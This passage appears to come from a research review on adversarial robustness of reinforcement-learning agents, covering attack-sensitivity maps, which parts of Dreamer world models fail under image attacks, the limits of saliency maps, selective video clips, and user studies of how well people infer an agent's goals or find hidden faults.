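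L = (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ

and finds the single direction G that best captures them all, which is the leading eigenvector of L. Because G has one number for each pixel, Korkmaz can display it as an image.

For example, if a screen has two pixels and the gradients for three images are (3, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1), the average squared sensitivity is 13/3 for the first pixel and 1/3 for the second, so G points entirely at the first pixel.

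To compare this map with one from another set of images, whose leading direction is G′, Korkmaz computes

Λ = (G′ᵀLG′) / (GᵀLG).

The score is 1 if the other direction captures the original sensitivity equally well and 0 if it captures none. In the example, a second map that pointed at the other pixel would score 1/13, or about 0.08.

In BankHeist, a repeat run without an attack scored 0.84, while runs under four different attacks scored between 0.17 and 0.34. The maps also differed between attacks, which is a reason to inspect a policy under more than one attacker. But in Pong, a repeat run without an attack scored only 0.49. A map from one set of episodes may therefore depend heavily on chance, so Korkmaz's comparison with a repeat run is a useful safeguard.

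Korkmaz then mapped agents trained with SA-DDQN. They still had sensitive directions, but these were more tightly concentrated than in ordinary agents and lay in different parts of the screen, so robust training had apparently moved the weak spots without removing them. In RoadRunner and Freeway, the robust agents' sensitivity also varied much more from one moment to the next.

SA-DDQN trains without an attacker, so this isn't overfitting to one. Sensitivity also doesn't necessarily lower return. In the motorway tests, the RAD-CHT agent still did well when an attacker changed many of its actions. The maps are best used to decide what a new attacker should target.

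### Which part of a world model fails

Some agents have several internal parts that an attack could exploit. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents from the Dreamer family, which learn a world model. Each agent compresses camera images into a latent state, a set of numbers that also retains information from earlier images, and learns to predict how this state will change. A policy network uses the latent state to choose actions, and a critic uses it to estimate future reward.

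The researchers attacked the images with five objectives, each aimed at a different part of the agent. They then counted which objective did the most damage in each of 80 cases (four agents on 20 tasks):

| What the attack tries to do | Cases in which it did the most damage |
|---|---|
| Lower the critic's estimate of future reward | 32 |
| Make the policy's choice of action more random | 28 |
| Move the policy's actions away from their normal values | 12 |
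| Move the latent state away from its normal value | 4 |
| Make the model's prediction disagree with what it observes | 4 |

The third objective is close to MaxDiff's, so testing only with that kind of attack would have missed the most damaging option in 68 of the 80 cases.

The counts don't show that the critic is the part that fails most often. In a Dreamer agent, as in PPO, the critic only guides training, so a false estimate can't by itself change how the robot moves. The attack presumably works because lowering the estimate shifts the latent state, which the policy network also uses. To locate the failure, researchers could give the policy network the normal latent state and the critic the attacked one, then swap them.

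Zhang and colleagues also varied the timing of the attacks on four tasks. Across the five objectives and a range of attack sizes, the most robust agent, R2-Dreamer, averaged 52 per cent of the maximum score when the attack lasted the whole episode, 71 per cent when it covered only the first half and 78 per cent when it covered only the second. They take this as a sign that early errors persist in the agent's memory. But an early attack may also leave the robot in a bad position, which would lower its score even if its memory were unaffected. Clearing the memory halfway through attacked and unattacked episodes would help to separate the two effects.

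### When saliency maps mislead

A saliency map is a heat map showing which parts of an image most influence a network's output. Researchers have often treated these maps as a record of what an agent pays attention to. Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested some plausible claims by changing the game. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and the ball can reach the top rows through a tunnel in the bricks. A bright patch over a tunnel on the saliency map suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the patch should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. But the patch faded when they moved the bricks left and grew stronger when they moved them right, so it depended on location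 as well as on the tunnel.

In Amidar, the score display was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's character. Changes to the score harmed the agent by different amounts, but the display's brightness hardly changed. The researchers found almost no relation between an enemy's brightness and its distance from the player, even when they moved the enemies, although enemies had seemed to brighten as they approached. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses but not for confirming them.

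On one frame of a task in which an arm reaches for a target, the least robust of the four world-model agents had the largest share of its saliency on the target, 3.7 per cent, and R2-Dreamer had the smallest, 3.0 per cent. A single frame can't establish a general pattern, but choosing the agent with the most sensible-looking saliency map would have meant choosing the least robust one here.

### Selected clips and what viewers learn from them

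Recordings of movement can leave out failures, even though they seem more direct, because someone has to choose which clips to show. If a robot falls in 20 per cent of episodes, a single random clip has an 80 per cent chance of showing no fall, and ten clips still have an 11 per cent chance of showing none. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends describing each kind of failure, reporting how often it occurs and adding images or videos. In its example, six policies trained on identical data had to move a bowl. One missed the bowl nine times and three never missed it, so a video of one of those three would not have shown this failure.

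Policy summaries choose the clips automatically. HIGHLIGHTS, a widely used method from 2018, picks states in which the agent's decision strongly affects its expected reward. This criterion resembles the state-importance weight in WocaR. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that such states are often important to every agent, such as those where the agent has to dodge an obstacle. If a good agent and a bad agent act alike in those states, their summaries may look alike.

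A summary of a robust policy drawn from unattacked episodes leaves out the states that only an attack would lead to, which is where overfitting would show. Summaries should therefore include episodes under new attackers. Uniformly sampled clips, which *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) used as a baseline for HIGHLIGHTS, also help because they show how the agent behaves most of the time.

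Viewers may misread even well-chosen clips. For *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), Towers, Du and colleagues trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. They asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from four kinds of explanation. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

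| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| Description and chart of the rewards it expects | 34.9% |
| Description of its next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

Videos were clearly the most helpful, but only 11 of the 100 people identified all four goals from them. When the agent was trying to lose a life, 49 per cent of answers said it was hunting ghosts or trying to survive. People apparently see sensible purposes in behaviour that has none, which is a reason to be cautious when interpreting the intuitive crouch as well as the strange hop.

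Towers and colleagues found no correlation between how well viewers said they understood an explanation and how accurate their answers were. More confident answers were more accurate when the explanation was a video, but less accurate when it was a description of the agent's next action. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore recommends testing what people can predict, such as the agent's next few actions or the action it considers worst.

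In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025), people watched robots move around small grids and then predicted their paths through new ones. Those who tried to work out what the robot was rewarded for did best, and people remembered a policy better if they had also corrected wrong demonstrations and explained their reasoning. But Narayan notes that earlier studies seem to have reached a limit on how well people understand complex policies, even with several kinds of help. The robots in Narayan's study always took the best path, so participants didn't have to predict failures.

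Two other studies come closer. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) tests whether explanations help non-experts identify why an agent failed, but only after the failure has happened. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), 13 graduate students looked for a hidden fault in how a simulated car drives. The car drives normally until a certain event, such as being in a particular lane next to another car, and then switches to a second policy, which in one version tries to hit other cars. The students had to find the trigger using either HIGHLIGHTS videos or a tool for requesting clips of particular situations.

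None of these studies asked people to watch a robust policy and predict which attacks would make it fail. The hidden-fault design could be adapted to test this. Before relying on raters' judgement of a hop or a crouch, researchers could build a walking policy that fails only when one particular reading is off by 0.05, mix its recordings with those of policies without that fault, and check whether raters pick it out.
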